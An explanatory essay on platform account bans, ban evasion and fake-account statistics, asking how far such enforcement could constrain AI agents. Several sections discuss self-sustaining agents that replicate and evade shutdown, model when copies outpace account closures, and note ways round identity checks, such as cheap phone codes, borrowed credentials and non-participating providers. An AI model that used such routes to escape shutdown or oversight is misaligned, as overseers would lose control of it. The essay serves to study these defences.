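# Account bans and ban evasion: what platform enforcement shows about constraining AI agents

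## How platforms block, ban and readmit accounts

An online service bans an account when it closes the account and refuses the user further access. Bans are one form of account-level enforcement, which means refusing, restricting or closing individual accounts rather than removing particular posts or prosecuting the people who wrote them. Social networks, marketplaces, email providers, cloud-computing firms and companies that sell access to AI models all ban accounts. Some banned users come back through another account, which is called ban evasion.

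Platforms developed their enforcement methods to stop human spammers, trolls and fraudsters. They now also have to deal with AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Closing a misbehaving agent's accounts looks like an easy way to stop it, provided it can't open more.

### What an account gives its holder

Under GitHub's *Terms of Service*, an account on the code-hosting site represents the user's "legal relationship" with the company, and a personal account also serves as the user's identity there. The account therefore gives its holder permission to use the service and a name that other people can connect to past activity. On a paid service, the provider also bills the holder through the account.

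An agent that works alone needs several accounts. Cloudflare (2026), a web infrastructure company, listed what a coding agent must get from a cloud provider before its software can go live: an account, a way to pay, and an API token, which is a secret string that lets a program act for the account. Accounts also depend on one another. *How to Drill Into Silos* (2024), which describes a method for opening research-only accounts across many services, puts the email account first because most other registrations require an address. Some services also require a payment card, a phone number that no other account uses, or a separate device. A software-writing agent would therefore need email, then code hosting, then cloud servers and a way to hold money. If its model runs on a company's machines, it also needs an account with that company, and it can't use the other accounts if it loses that one.

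The idea of an agent that looks after all this for itself got an influential definition in 2023. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, wrote for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They called the capability "autonomous replication and adaptation" and said that an AI system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

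- earn an income, perhaps from freelance jobs or from cybercrime
- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into more computing power
- install its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another

METR deliberately left escape from a developer's control off the list, so that the definition would still be useful if someone leaked or stole the weights. Accounts aren't on the list either, but it is hard to see how a system would rent a server or get paid for freelance work without them. The term "self-sustaining agent" explicitly includes accounts, since it means an AI agent that obtains the computing power, money and accounts it needs to keep running without human help.

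METR's test agents, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude model, fell far short of this. They often failed to create accounts with services such as email providers, so the testers gave them credentials for most of the twelve tasks. In one test, a simulated phishing attack on a consenting student, the agent tried to register with two web-hosting firms. A security check deterred it at the first, and at the second it got stuck clicking the wrong part of the page. These results are too old to show what agents can do in 2026, though the definition is much less dated.

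### Sign-up checks

Enforcement starts before an account exists, with sign-up checks, which are any tests at registration. A cloud provider may use several in a row. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, asks for an email address, contact details, a payment method, a billing address and a phone number, then sends a code to that number. It may also use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that most people can solve but programs, at least originally, could not.

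Each check gives the platform one narrow fact. A confirmation email shows that the applicant can read a certain mailbox, and a phone code shows that the applicant can receive messages at a certain number, which may be borrowed. AWS places a small hold on the applicant's card and requires the billing address to match the bank's record, which shows that some bank has this customer on file. A network-address check shows where the connection appears to come from. Only an identity check ties the account to a verified person or company, and most services don't run one on ordinary users.

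Many services check little when someone opens an account. *INFERMAL* (2025) compared 31 domain registrars, the firms that sell web addresses, and found that 26 sent confirmation emails. 23 checked that phone numbers were in a valid format, but only 6 tested whether the numbers worked. GitHub requires a human to create each account, and allows each person one free personal account plus one "machine account" for automated tasks. But the only personal information it requires for a free account is a valid email address.

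Some refusals happen before a visitor reaches the sign-up form. Schultz (2019), Facebook's head of analytics at the time, explained in *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?* that the company blocks whole ranges of network addresses from reaching the site. Facebook estimated that this stopped millions of fake accounts a day, but it could not count the attempts or the honest people using those addresses, because blocked visitors never reach the form.

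Honest applicants also fail the visible checks. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) cites an older experiment in which only 48.5% of people solved a CAPTCHA on the first try, and adds that no design can be accessible to everyone. A check can also admit the same operator repeatedly. Thomas and colleagues studied Google accounts that had passed phone verification and found that 58% of the abusive ones were tied to phone numbers used for five or more accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to show that one phone number is poor evidence of one person.

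Some companies are removing account checks for agents. Since April 2026, an agent has been able to open a Cloudflare account for a user whose identity the payments firm Stripe vouches for. The user must accept the terms, and Stripe caps the agent's spending at $100 a month per provider by default. In *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque describe ordinary sign-up as "a wall built for humans". Their alternative requires no sign-up, but the account disappears after 60 minutes unless a person claims it. Cloudflare acknowledges that it is hard to offer free trials to agents with no stable identity when one person can start dozens of agents.

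### Detection after registration

Once an account exists, the platform can monitor its activity. According to Schultz, Facebook's systems checked new accounts in their first minutes for suspicious patterns in email addresses, suspicious actions, and signals common to earlier fake accounts. Most of the accounts the company removed at that time were removed within minutes of their creation.

The fake accounts that survive are harder to detect. They show few signs of being fake at first, so Facebook gave them the benefit of the doubt until they did something bad or another user reported them. *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (2023) calls this the "early detection paradox", because the usual algorithms need an account's friendships and posts to recognise it as fake, but the platform hoped to prevent those friendships and posts. On a cloud server there may be no friends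 or posts to examine, only payments, network connections and usage.

Honest users can also look like spammers. Schultz's examples include a sociable newcomer who sends out lots of friend requests, teenagers who message constantly, and older people who have only just got online. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta, puts the number of errors at thousands to millions when a large social network runs even the best classifier on every account or action. That range is plausible, since wrongly flagging one in ten thousand honest accounts would mean 100,000 mistakes on a network with a billion of them.

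Platforms also differ in what they count as a fake account. The term generally means an account that misrepresents who or what runs it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes both accounts created with malicious intent to break its rules and personal profiles that represent a business or a pet, although Meta gives priority to accounts meant to cause harm.

### The ban

Permanent closure is the most severe response to abuse. Wilson and colleagues list milder ones: warnings, strikes, reduced visibility, a CAPTCHA before posting, deletion of the content, and temporary suspension. They argue that the platform's real problem is choosing among these, because every response that hinders abusers also annoys or excludes honest people. They built a system that predicts the effect of each response and chooses accordingly, and tested it against automated data collection. Compared with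 hand-written rules, it cut abuse by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, with no measured harm to ordinary use. They attribute the difference to how mature the systems on each network already were.

Meta can permanently ban an account for a single grave violation, or when strikes for ordinary violations, which expire after a year, reach a threshold. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) was the first case in which the Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered a permanent ban. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised how Meta reached it, because nobody had reviewed the threats until the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. By then Meta had already restricted the account ten times, but those restrictions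 only stopped it from broadcasting live.

Platforms leave dangerous accounts open, but they also close innocent ones, and how often is unknown. The Board received more than 750 public comments, largely from people who didn't understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said that Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child-exploitation material, and others said that hackers had been using their accounts. Some reported that Meta rejected their appeals within moments. These comments don't show how often platforms make mistakes, because the people who write in are the ones with a grievance. The companies' appeal figures don't show it either, because the companies judge the appeals themselves. YouTube, for example, said in October 2025 that it upholds most of the terminations that creators appeal.

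### The attempt to return

A ban closes an account, but the operator, whether a person, a company or an agent, keeps the same skills, money and motives. Platforms therefore write their rules against the operator. Reddit, for example, does not allow permanently banned users to register new accounts, according to Dr_Jeff's summary of its terms in *Users who have been permanently banned from this service are not allowed*. But a platform can see only accounts, so to enforce a rule against an operator it needs linkage, which means recognising from devices, networks, payments, writing or behaviour that two accounts have the same operator. The banned account is then called the parent and the later one the child.

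Platforms match accounts to banned users by probability, as the streaming site Twitch does. In the BBC's 2021 article *Twitch unleashes AI tool to spot banned users*, the company described software that compares people entering a chat with accounts already banned from it. The software withholds messages from "likely" evaders, while "possible" evaders can post as normal but are flagged to moderators. Neither label leads to an automatic ban because, as Silicon Republic reported, Twitch expected the tool to miss some evaders and flag some innocent users.

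Linking accounts more aggressively can go badly wrong. Global Voices' *In the Fight Against Pro-Kremlin Bots, Tech Companies Are Suspending Regular Users* (2018) reports that after Reddit drew up a list of suspicious accounts, Twitter restricted nearly all of the 106 Twitter accounts whose usernames matched the list, including some that belonged to genuine users. Even correct links can cause harm if the original ban was wrong. Some people who wrote to the Oversight Board had opened a new account just to buy access to Meta's paid support, and some said that Meta then closed the new account too, for evading the ban they were trying to contest.

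Even if a company links all of a person's accounts on its own services, it can't ban them from another company's. In the Instagram case, Meta also closed other accounts it had linked to the same man, but he kept posting elsewhere, to a much smaller audience.

YouTube's pilot program lets some banned users request a new channel after waiting a year from the termination.

### What it costs to stay

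How much all this hinders a determined operator comes down to a short calculation. Let *N* be the average number of fake accounts that the operator has alive at any moment, *a* the number of new working accounts it opens per day, and *T* the average account lifetime in days, from opening to closure. If openings and closures run at a steady pace, then

*N* = *a* × *T*

This is Little's law, a standard result about queues. For example, if ten customers enter a shop each hour and each stays half an hour, the shop has five customers in it on average.

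Now let *c* be the average cost of one attempt to open an account, in money and effort, and *s* the share of attempts that succeed. One working account then costs *c*/*s*, since the operator pays for the failures too. That is the replacement cost. To keep *N* accounts alive the operator must open *N*/*T* new ones a day, so the daily bill is

*N* · *c* / (*s* · *T*)

Suppose an operator wants to keep 20 accounts live. Each attempt to create one costs $0.50 (*c*), a quarter of attempts succeed (*s*), and accounts last 10 days (*T*). The operator needs 2 new accounts a day, which takes 8 attempts and costs $4. Doubling the lifetime to 20 days halves the daily cost to $2, because the operator then needs only 1 new account a day, or 4 attempts. A platform can raise the operator's costs through harder sign-up checks, which raise *c* or lower *s*, or through faster detection, which shortens *T*.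 Good linkage can do both, by blocking a child account at sign-up or catching it early.

Two cautions go with the formula. An account that the platform closes within minutes can count as a failed attempt or as a success with a tiny lifetime, but not as both. And *c* is easy to overestimate. Maleki and colleagues point out that if one phone number can verify five accounts, the operator pays for a fifth of a number each time. On published prices for phone verification, they found that charging every account for its own number overstates the operator's cost by a factor of between 1.6 and 4.3. (Actual market prices need a section of their own.)

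However, accounts that share a phone number or a card are easier to link, so the platform may close all twenty on the same afternoon. An average cost doesn't show this risk, because the operator's bill over a year might be the same. But an agent whose only server depended on one of those accounts would stop running and could not open another account.

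## Three views of what account bans achieve

How much a ban hurts an operator depends on what the lost account was worth and how hard it is to replace. People who have studied bans disagree about both. Some hold that bans suppress abuse, because platforms catch most fake accounts early and wear down the operators who return. Others hold that bans mostly produce turnover, with operators opening new accounts and continuing the abuse. A third view, the scarcity view, is that a ban constrains an operator only when the account depends on something they can't easily get again, such as a verified identity, a payment record, a device or a long reputation.

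Several of the people below partly agree with all three views. Most of them were writing about human spammers, propagandists and fraudsters, so applying their arguments to AI agents is a further inference that they didn't make.

### Suppression

Platforms defend account bans mainly by pointing to their speed. Schultz gives the example of a spammer who tries to open a million accounts from one network address. Facebook spots the pattern and removes the accounts before any of them counts as active, so the spammer gains nothing. On this argument, it hardly matters that the spammer can try again, as long as Facebook removes the new accounts just as fast.

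The platforms' case can't rest on huge removal totals alone. It also requires that few fake accounts survive and that those accounts reach few people. Schultz said of the accounts that Facebook removes before anyone sees them, "we haven't prevented any harm to our users". Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people at the end of 2025, which is not negligible even if Meta's broad definition includes pet profiles.

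*The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter* (Berger and Perez, 2016) examined the Islamic State supporters who had returned most often after being suspended. These users opened new accounts quickly but rarely regained their earlier reach, even when Twitter left the new accounts alone for several days. The finding counters the claim, made by some supporters and some counterterrorism professionals, that suspensions were futile because users would simply open new accounts.

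The reason is that suspended users can easily open a new account but can't easily regain their audience. Every follower has to find the new account and choose to follow it, and some won't bother. Twitter also typically deleted a suspended user's old posts. Some returning users may have toned down their behaviour to avoid another suspension, but Berger and Perez count that as a success too, since the result is still less activity. Rebuilding also takes time. Berger told Business Insider, in *ISIS is losing its best recruiting tool*, that supporters were spending far more time "just trying to stay online rather than do the work".

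A little arithmetic makes the point clearer. Suppose each account gains *g* followers a day and lasts *T* days. At any moment an operator's accounts are on average halfway through their lives, so each has about *gT*/2 followers. *N* accounts together then have an audience of

*N* · *g* · *T* / 2

The operator in the earlier example has 20 accounts that last 10 days each. If every account gains 30 followers a day, the total audience is 3,000. If the platform starts closing accounts after 5 days, the operator can keep 20 alive by opening them twice as fast, but the audience falls to 1,500. If the operator can't open them any faster, it is left with 10 accounts and 750 followers. Real followings don't grow at a constant rate, and some people will follow more than one of the accounts. Even so, the operator can buy more accounts, but each will have less time to gain followers.

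*Disrupting Daesh*, a study of jihadist accounts on Twitter in early 2017, describes a later stage of the same campaign. By then many Islamic State supporters had dropped the flags, slogans and recognisable names from their profiles to avoid suspension, which hid them from other supporters as well as from Twitter. The study concludes that for most supporters the drawbacks of staying had come to outweigh the benefits, and that their community on Twitter had almost ceased to exist.

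It is unclear how much of this was due to the bans. Islamic State was also losing territory, and Berger and Perez mention the deaths of some prominent users in Syria and the group's growing worries about security. The George Washington University Program on Extremism's *Digital Decay* (2017) calls the decline "complex" and "nonlinear". However, *Disrupting Daesh* found that Twitter suspended supporters of other jihadist groups much less, and that those accounts had far more followers. The researchers picked that comparison group for convenience, so the contrast only suggests that the bans mattered. Still, they very likely had some effect.

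None of these writers discusses AI agents, and their reasoning extends to an agent only if the agent loses something each time it restarts. An agent that runs a popular channel would lose its subscribers, just as a person would, but one that rents a server for an afternoon and copies its files elsewhere before the ban might lose almost nothing. Berger and Perez also suggest that some returning users got discouraged, and it isn't obvious that software would.

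### Turnover

University of Cambridge researchers studied the supply side of this cycle by tracking the price of getting past phone verification on more than 500 services. Their paper in *Science*, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), describes a "thriving market". Co-author Jon Roozenbeek is quoted in Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* as calling the costs "absolutely trivial".

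If that is right, a ban works like a small fee. Under the formula for the cost of staying, a short account lifetime adds to an operator's costs only in proportion to the price of a replacement. The operator in the earlier example paid $4 a day to keep 20 accounts running, which is too little to stop most fraudsters. Halving the accounts' lifetimes would raise that to $8 a day.

But a phone code doesn't guarantee a working account. WhatsApp responded to the research by saying that it also uses "technical and behavioral signals" to screen users, and Reuters noted that an account that passes the phone check can still be blocked later. The Cambridge team opened some accounts to test the market, so the codes work at least sometimes. Their prices don't show how long such an account survives or what it can do in that time.

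Some kinds of abuse don't need an account to last long. *Disrupting Daesh* also found people using throwaway accounts with no followers to spread links to Islamic State propaganda. Twitter closed most of these accounts within about a day, and a similar number of new ones appeared to distribute the next day's material. The bans that broke up a community therefore did much less to stop people distributing links. In the audience formula, *g* didn't matter to the people running these accounts, because they had no following to lose.

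Votes work in a similar way. An account on a link-sharing site can do damage with its first vote, so it doesn't need a long life or a loyal audience. Digg, one such site, found this when it relaunched. In March 2026 its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, announced deep staff cuts, and the company closed its public trial. Mezzell wrote that spammers had arrived within hours and that Digg had banned tens of thousands of accounts without getting the problem under control, even with outside help (Slashdot, 2026).

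Digg is valuable evidence because Mezzell blamed "sophisticated AI agents" along with other automated accounts. But the case doesn't isolate the effect of bots, because Aaj TV's *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge*, which carries a Reuters report, says that the company had also failed to establish itself against existing rivals. Digg was also a small company that had only just reopened, so its failure to control bots doesn't mean that Meta would fail too.

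A more drastic version of the turnover argument concerns self-sustaining agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers "rogue replication", in which such an agent also copies itself and evades shutdown. Its copies would be spread across systems belonging to many organisations, and since nobody has authority over all of them, "no party can enforce shutdown". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise argues that switching off servers, or monitoring the requests that programs send to a service, would stop working once an AI system could replicate reliably. METR has also written about rogue replication and doubts that authorities and companies could shut such agents down.

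This is a serious worry, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of a central authority alone. Suppose each copy of an agent sets up *b* new copies a day, and runs for *T* days before somebody closes the accounts it depends on. It then leaves behind

*b* × *T*

successors. If this number stays above one, the population tends to grow. If it stays below one, the population dies out, just as an epidemic does when each patient infects fewer than one other person. For example, a copy that sets up one successor every 5 days and lasts 10 days leaves two. If companies cut its lifetime to 4 days, it leaves 0.8 on average, and the population shrinks. They wouldn't have to catch every copy at once or take orders from a common authority. They would have to be quick, and they would have to stay quick as the agents adapted.

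That reassurance has two big gaps. A copy on a hijacked computer has no account to close, so a ban can't shorten the time it runs. The calculation also treats the copies as independent, while real copies could share money or warn each other about which companies had started to close accounts. Sharing money also makes copies easier to link, though.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on AI and cryptocurrency, cites 2025 tests in which models could perform many of the separate steps of replicating themselves, including starting servers at cloud companies, but couldn't complete the process from start to finish. They had particular trouble with identity verification, which suggests that it was the strongest barrier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warned that the remaining barriers could fall within the next few generations of models, so these results are a weak guide to what agents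 can do at the end of 2026.

### Scarcity

If an operator can replace an account for pennies, a platform could tie each account to something that costs far more or that nobody can buy. *Personhood Credentials* proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer would give each person only one. A service could then ban the credential along with the account, so the holder couldn't use it to register again.

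They make this case with AI in mind. Spammers have always been able to start again after a ban, but someone had to do the work, and the paper argues that AI reduces "the manual work needed to get a new botnet running again" (a botnet is a group of automated accounts or machines under common control). They also doubt most of the checks platforms use today, because they think phone numbers, payment cards, hardware identifiers and photographs of identity documents often won't withstand highly capable AI. So they accept much of the turnover view, at least for accounts that rely on those checks.

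A limit on credentials differs from a higher price because the operator eventually runs out of attempts, whereas in the earlier formula it could always pay for another. Suppose an operator can obtain three credentials, loses one with every ban, and runs one account at a time for 10 days before the service catches it. After 30 days the operator has no credentials left, however much money it has. It could get around the limit by borrowing or buying other people's credentials, and the researchers expect businesses to spring up around this if services don't limit how often a credential can be used.

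Proposals for customer checks at computing providers focus on a different scarce resource, computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommends that the US government make cloud companies verify large customers much as banks do. Providers would check a company's registration, directors and ultimate owners. The paper points out that nobody can take back an exported AI chip, while a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. This is a good argument that a ban matters more on a cloud server than on a social network, since it would stop an agent running on the server rather than just deny a propagandist a place to speak.

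Egan and Heim were mostly concerned with companies that train powerful models, and with Chinese access to American chips. In a footnote, they extend the idea to AI agents, describing a hypothetical model that spreads like a computer worm and seeks more computing power. They write that providers should make sure whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. But their scheme would apply only to customers who use about as much computing power as it took to train the leading models of 2023, and they largely set aside the power needed to run a model. An agent renting a few servers would fall far below that threshold, so the scheme as drafted wouldn't catch the agent in the footnote, though a stricter version might.

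They also expect people to try to get around the checks. Banks have struggled with shell companies, which exist on paper to hide their owners, and with customers who split large transactions to stay under the reporting limit. A customer could split up computing work in the same way. To notice this, providers would need to link the customer's activity across competing companies, but antitrust law may discourage those companies from sharing information.

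*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes much further and deals with agents directly. It proposes a register that ties every agent engaged in consequential activity to an identified legal person. Participating organisations would refuse unregistered agents. The more organisations took part, the fewer resources an unregistered, self-copying agent could reach.

This is probably true on average, but an agent can choose its provider. If 95 out of 100 cloud companies refuse unregistered agents, it can go to one of the other five. Partial adoption still helps, because those five may be expensive or unreliable, and larger companies may refuse to deal with them. But 95% adoption provides less than 95% of the benefit of full adoption. The proposal also leaves hijacked computers to network security, which is reasonable, but it means that registration can't be the whole defence.

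Reddit has adopted a much lighter check. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the aim was to confirm that "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is", according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that only accounts that look automated have to pass the test, and that Reddit may restrict those that fail.

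A test that proves a user is human could stop an agent with nobody around to help it. It does less to prevent ban evasion, because the banned person can presumably pass the test again. To make a ban last, the service needs to know that a new user is the person it banned, or at least that this person has already used up their allowance. Proof of humanity and proof of uniqueness are easy to confuse in arguments about bots.

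### Where the views overlap

The Cambridge researchers only partly share the turnover view. Their main finding is that fake accounts are cheap, but they also found large price differences between places and services. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, passing a phone check costs nearly fifty times as much in Japan as in Britain, which the researchers attribute to the price of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. Anton Dek, another of the researchers, thought high prices probably reduce malicious activity. The team suggests regulating SIM cards, which is a scarcity argument.

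They also explain why scarcity in one country may not protect the people who live there if operators can substitute cheaper accounts from another. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election, and most readers won't notice. On WhatsApp and Telegram, the phone number shows the country, so an operator who wants to look local has to pay the local price.

Berger and Perez's evidence also fits the scarcity view rather well. Even without identity checks, a following is scarce because it takes months to build and can't easily be moved. The same would apply to a seller's ratings or a programmer's record of accepted work, but not to an account whose holder needs only a server and a valid card.

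Making accounts scarce through good identity checks would make each ban more effective, but a service would still have to notice abuse before it could ban anyone. Until then, a verified operator could do as much damage as an anonymous one.

### The questions that divide them

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts, and evidence could settle at least some of it:

- **What do counts of removed accounts measure?** A platform that removes a billion crude fakes may have stopped a billion attempts at abuse, or may have watched a few spammers run the same program over and over. The suppression view needs evidence about the accounts that survive.
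- **How many banned users return without the platform recognising them?** The returning users whom researchers can follow are the ones who make themselves recognisable. If most others come back unnoticed and carry on as before, the turnover view gains a lot.
- **What does a working replacement cost?** A phone code is cheap, but the full cost includes failed attempts, the other checks and whatever the operator has to rebuild afterwards.
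- **Do AI companies do better than social networks?** They bill many of their customers and can study how those customers use a model, which may make linkage easier. Resellers may make it harder again.
- **How do AI agents fare at sign-up?** If agents can now open accounts without help, a ban costs their operators hardly any labour. If they still get stuck, then sign-up checks hold back self-sustaining agents more than they hold back people.
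- **Do identity checks hold?** The scarcity view fails if operators can cheaply forge, borrow, buy or steal the verified identities, or if there is always another provider that doesn't ask for one.
- **Does evidence about human operators carry over?** Bans on extremists worked partly through lost audiences and perhaps through discouragement. An agent may have no audience and may not get discouraged, but it may depend on a server or a model account that a person could do without.

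## What counts of removed fake accounts measure

Facebook disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, up from 1.2 billion in the previous quarter (Youn, 2019, *Facebook takes down more than 3 billion fake accounts in 6 months*). This is the peak of the series, but on its own it fits the suppression view and the turnover view equally well.

Recent totals are lower but still vary a lot. Meta (2026) told a committee of the British Parliament that they had ranged from 1.4 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 687 million in the second quarter of 2025. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the European Union's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, gives totals for the next two quarters and Facebook's prevalence, the estimated share of active accounts that are fake at a given time. The table adds older prevalence estimates from Facebook's *An Update on How We Are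 Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) and Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022).

| Quarter | Fake accounts Facebook removed | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2019 | 2.19 billion | 5% of monthly active accounts |
| Q4 2021 | 1.7 billion | 5% of monthly active users |
| Q1 2025 | 1 billion | 3% of monthly active users |
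| Q2 2025 | 687 million | 4% of monthly active users |
| Q3 2025 | 692 million | 4% of daily active people |
| Q4 2025 | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily active people |

All of these figures use Facebook's broad definition of fake accounts, which includes pet profiles. The removal totals leave out sign-ups that Facebook blocked, so they count only accounts that existed, even if just for a few minutes. The prevalence estimates switch from monthly to daily users halfway through 2025, so the last two aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

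Removals vary by a factor of three across the table, while prevalence stays between 3% and 5%. The two don't reliably move in opposite directions either. Between the first and second quarters of 2025, removals fell by about a third and prevalence rose. But between the third and fourth quarters, removals rose by almost 60% and prevalence rose again. Meta rounds prevalence to whole percentages, so these small changes in prevalence may mean little, but most of the removals seem to have little to do with the fake accounts that people encounter.

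Schultz admitted in 2019 that crude mass registrations "can totally dominate our numbers", and recommended looking at prevalence instead.

Meta says prevalence held steady in most policy areas in the first half of 2026, and it names nudity and graphic violence as the exceptions. This suggests that the share of fake accounts didn't change much.

### How Meta estimates prevalence

To estimate how much forbidden content people see, Meta samples content views and has at least two reviewers label each item. A third reviewer settles disagreements. Estimating what share of active accounts is fake requires a different sample.

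Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the American securities regulator, describes a closely related estimate. Reviewers check a limited sample of accounts for details and behaviour that seem inauthentic. The estimate covers "violating" accounts, such as bots and spammers, across Meta's main apps, and excludes anyone who has at least one legitimate account. Meta estimated the share at under 5% of its daily users in the fourth quarter of 2025, and attributed the increase from its previous estimate to a change of method. The same change could explain the rise from 4% to 5% on Facebook, though Meta's European report doesn't mention a change of method.

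Reviewers' mistakes are probably a bigger problem than sampling error. Suppose reviewers label 10,000 randomly chosen accounts and call 5% of them fake. The usual margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points either way. But if the reviewers recognise only half of the fakes, the true figure is 10%, and a larger sample won't reveal the mistake. A convincing fake can fool a reviewer for the same reason it got past the software. Meta concedes in its filing that the real number may differ significantly from its estimate.

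Changes in how reviewers work can also affect the result. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an apparent rise in several kinds of forbidden content largely to new training and review procedures. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence starting with the next reports. These tools may well be more accurate than people, but they make it harder to compare 2026 with earlier years.

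The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Meta's figures for the fourth quarter of 2021, including the 1.7 billion removals and the 5% prevalence, and concluded that Meta had stated them fairly in all material respects. However, it gave no assurance about Meta's "identifying, labeling, or actioning of violating content", so the auditors checked the controls and calculations but not whether the accounts Meta called fake were fake.

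Meta also publishes a 99.9% "proactive rate" for the fourth quarter of 2025, which is the share of removed fake accounts that Meta found before a user reported them. The rate leaves out fake accounts that are never removed, so it doesn't show what share of all fake accounts Meta catches. If Facebook deleted a billion crude fake accounts at sign-up and missed 100 million convincing ones, the rate could still be 99.9%. Ignoring users' reports would raise the rate, because fewer removals would start with a report.

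### Why the totals rise and fall

The count of removed accounts can rise because spammers are trying to create more fakes, or because the platform has got better at finding fakes it used to miss. Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, blamed the 2019 peak on automated attempts to create large numbers of accounts at once. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data*, offers both explanations for a sharp rise in removals at TikTok's American operation and can't tell which is right.

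Reported removals can rise because a platform changes how it counts them. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) attributes the rise between the first and second quarters of 2023 to such a change. European law had lengthened the period in which users could appeal, so Meta changed the period it used for counting fake accounts. The same page reports that a bug made prevalence look slightly too high in early 2024.

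A falling count is just as ambiguous. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Facebook's removals of fake accounts dropped from 1.4 billion to 1 billion in early 2025, just after Meta had relaxed some of its moderation. Meta may have searched less thoroughly for fake accounts, spammers may have tried to create fewer of them, or Facebook may have blocked more attempts at sign-up, which the count excludes.

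TikTok's American operation reports both stages, and its figures show how much that last possibility matters. In the second quarter of 2026 it removed 14.6 million fake accounts and prevented the creation of another 64.8 million spam accounts, more than four for every account it removed. If it reported as Facebook does, its report would include only the 14.6 million removals. If it had let all the blocked accounts register and deleted them a minute later, it could have reported 79.4 million removals, but users would have been no better protected.

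TikTok's worldwide removals swing about as widely as Facebook's. They came to 77 million in the second quarter of 2025, according to HapaKenya's *TikTok Q2 2025 report details massive Global content enforcement* (2025), and 147.7 million in the fourth, according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026). They then fell to a little over 86 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Khusoko, 2026). The danger to TikTok's users is very unlikely to have doubled in six months and then almost halved in three. Some of the drop may come from a change in which accounts were counted, if the worldwide total stopped including American accounts once a separate company took over the American service in January.

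The count also depends on whether banned operators come back. The operator in the earlier example keeps 20 accounts running at a time, and each lasts 10 days, so the platform removes 2 a day, or 180 in a 90-day quarter. If the platform catches each account in half the time and the operator still replaces every loss, removals double to 360. If the operator instead gives up after the first round of bans, which is the best outcome for the platform, it reports only 20 removals, the fewest of the three cases.

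For the same reason, no removal count gives the number of operators. A million removed accounts could belong to a million people or to one person with a script. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how Meta removed about 9,000 "assets", a term that includes accounts and pages, from a single terrorist organisation that was trying to re-establish itself on Meta's services. The six covert influence networks that Meta reported in early 2026, from Russia, China, Iran and Pakistan, had only about 1,450 Facebook accounts in total, or roughly 240 each on average, which is too few to show in a rounded quarterly total.

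Even an enormous criminal industry adds little to the totals of removed fake accounts. Meta says it removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025, while Facebook's quarterly totals for that year added up to about 3.5 billion. Ban totals from AI companies such as Anthropic have the same limitation, because they also count accounts. To count operators, a company would first need to link the accounts run by the same operator.

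### A misleading average lifetime

It is tempting to combine the two series to work out how long a fake account survives. If the stock of live accounts is steady, openings match removals, and Little's law gives an average lifetime of

*T* = stock ÷ daily removals

Meta's European report gives the prevalence of fake accounts on Facebook as a share of Facebook's daily users, so calculating their number requires Facebook's own daily user count. Meta (2026) reported 3.58 billion daily users in December 2025, but that figure covers all its apps. Social Media Today multiplied Facebook's 4% by a similar company-wide figure to get more than 140 million fake profiles, which is probably too many for Facebook alone.

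Suppose that Facebook has 2 billion daily users. At 5% prevalence, 100 million of them are fake. Facebook removed 1.1 billion accounts over the 92 days of the fourth quarter, or about 12 million a day. The apparent lifetime is then

100 million ÷ 12 million per day ≈ 8 days

Using all 3.58 billion people would raise the estimate to only 15 days. Either way, Facebook appears to remove the typical fake account in a week or two.

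But perhaps almost no account lives for about 8 days. The accounts that Facebook removes within minutes make up most of the daily removals and almost none of the stock. The stock consists of accounts that got through the early checks. If only a share *q* of the removed accounts got that far, the average lifetime of those survivors is

*T*ₛ = stock ÷ (*q* × daily removals)

If *q* is 10%, the survivors last 83 days on average. If it is 1%, only 120,000 of each day's removals come from the long-lived group, and the survivors last 833 days on average, more than two years. The estimate depends almost entirely on *q*, and Meta doesn't say what it is.

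The minutes-old accounts add little to the stock. If 99% of the 12 million last 10 minutes each, only about 80,000 of them exist at any moment. If spammers doubled their crude attacks, the apparent lifetime would fall to about 4 days, even though the surviving fakes lasted as long as before.

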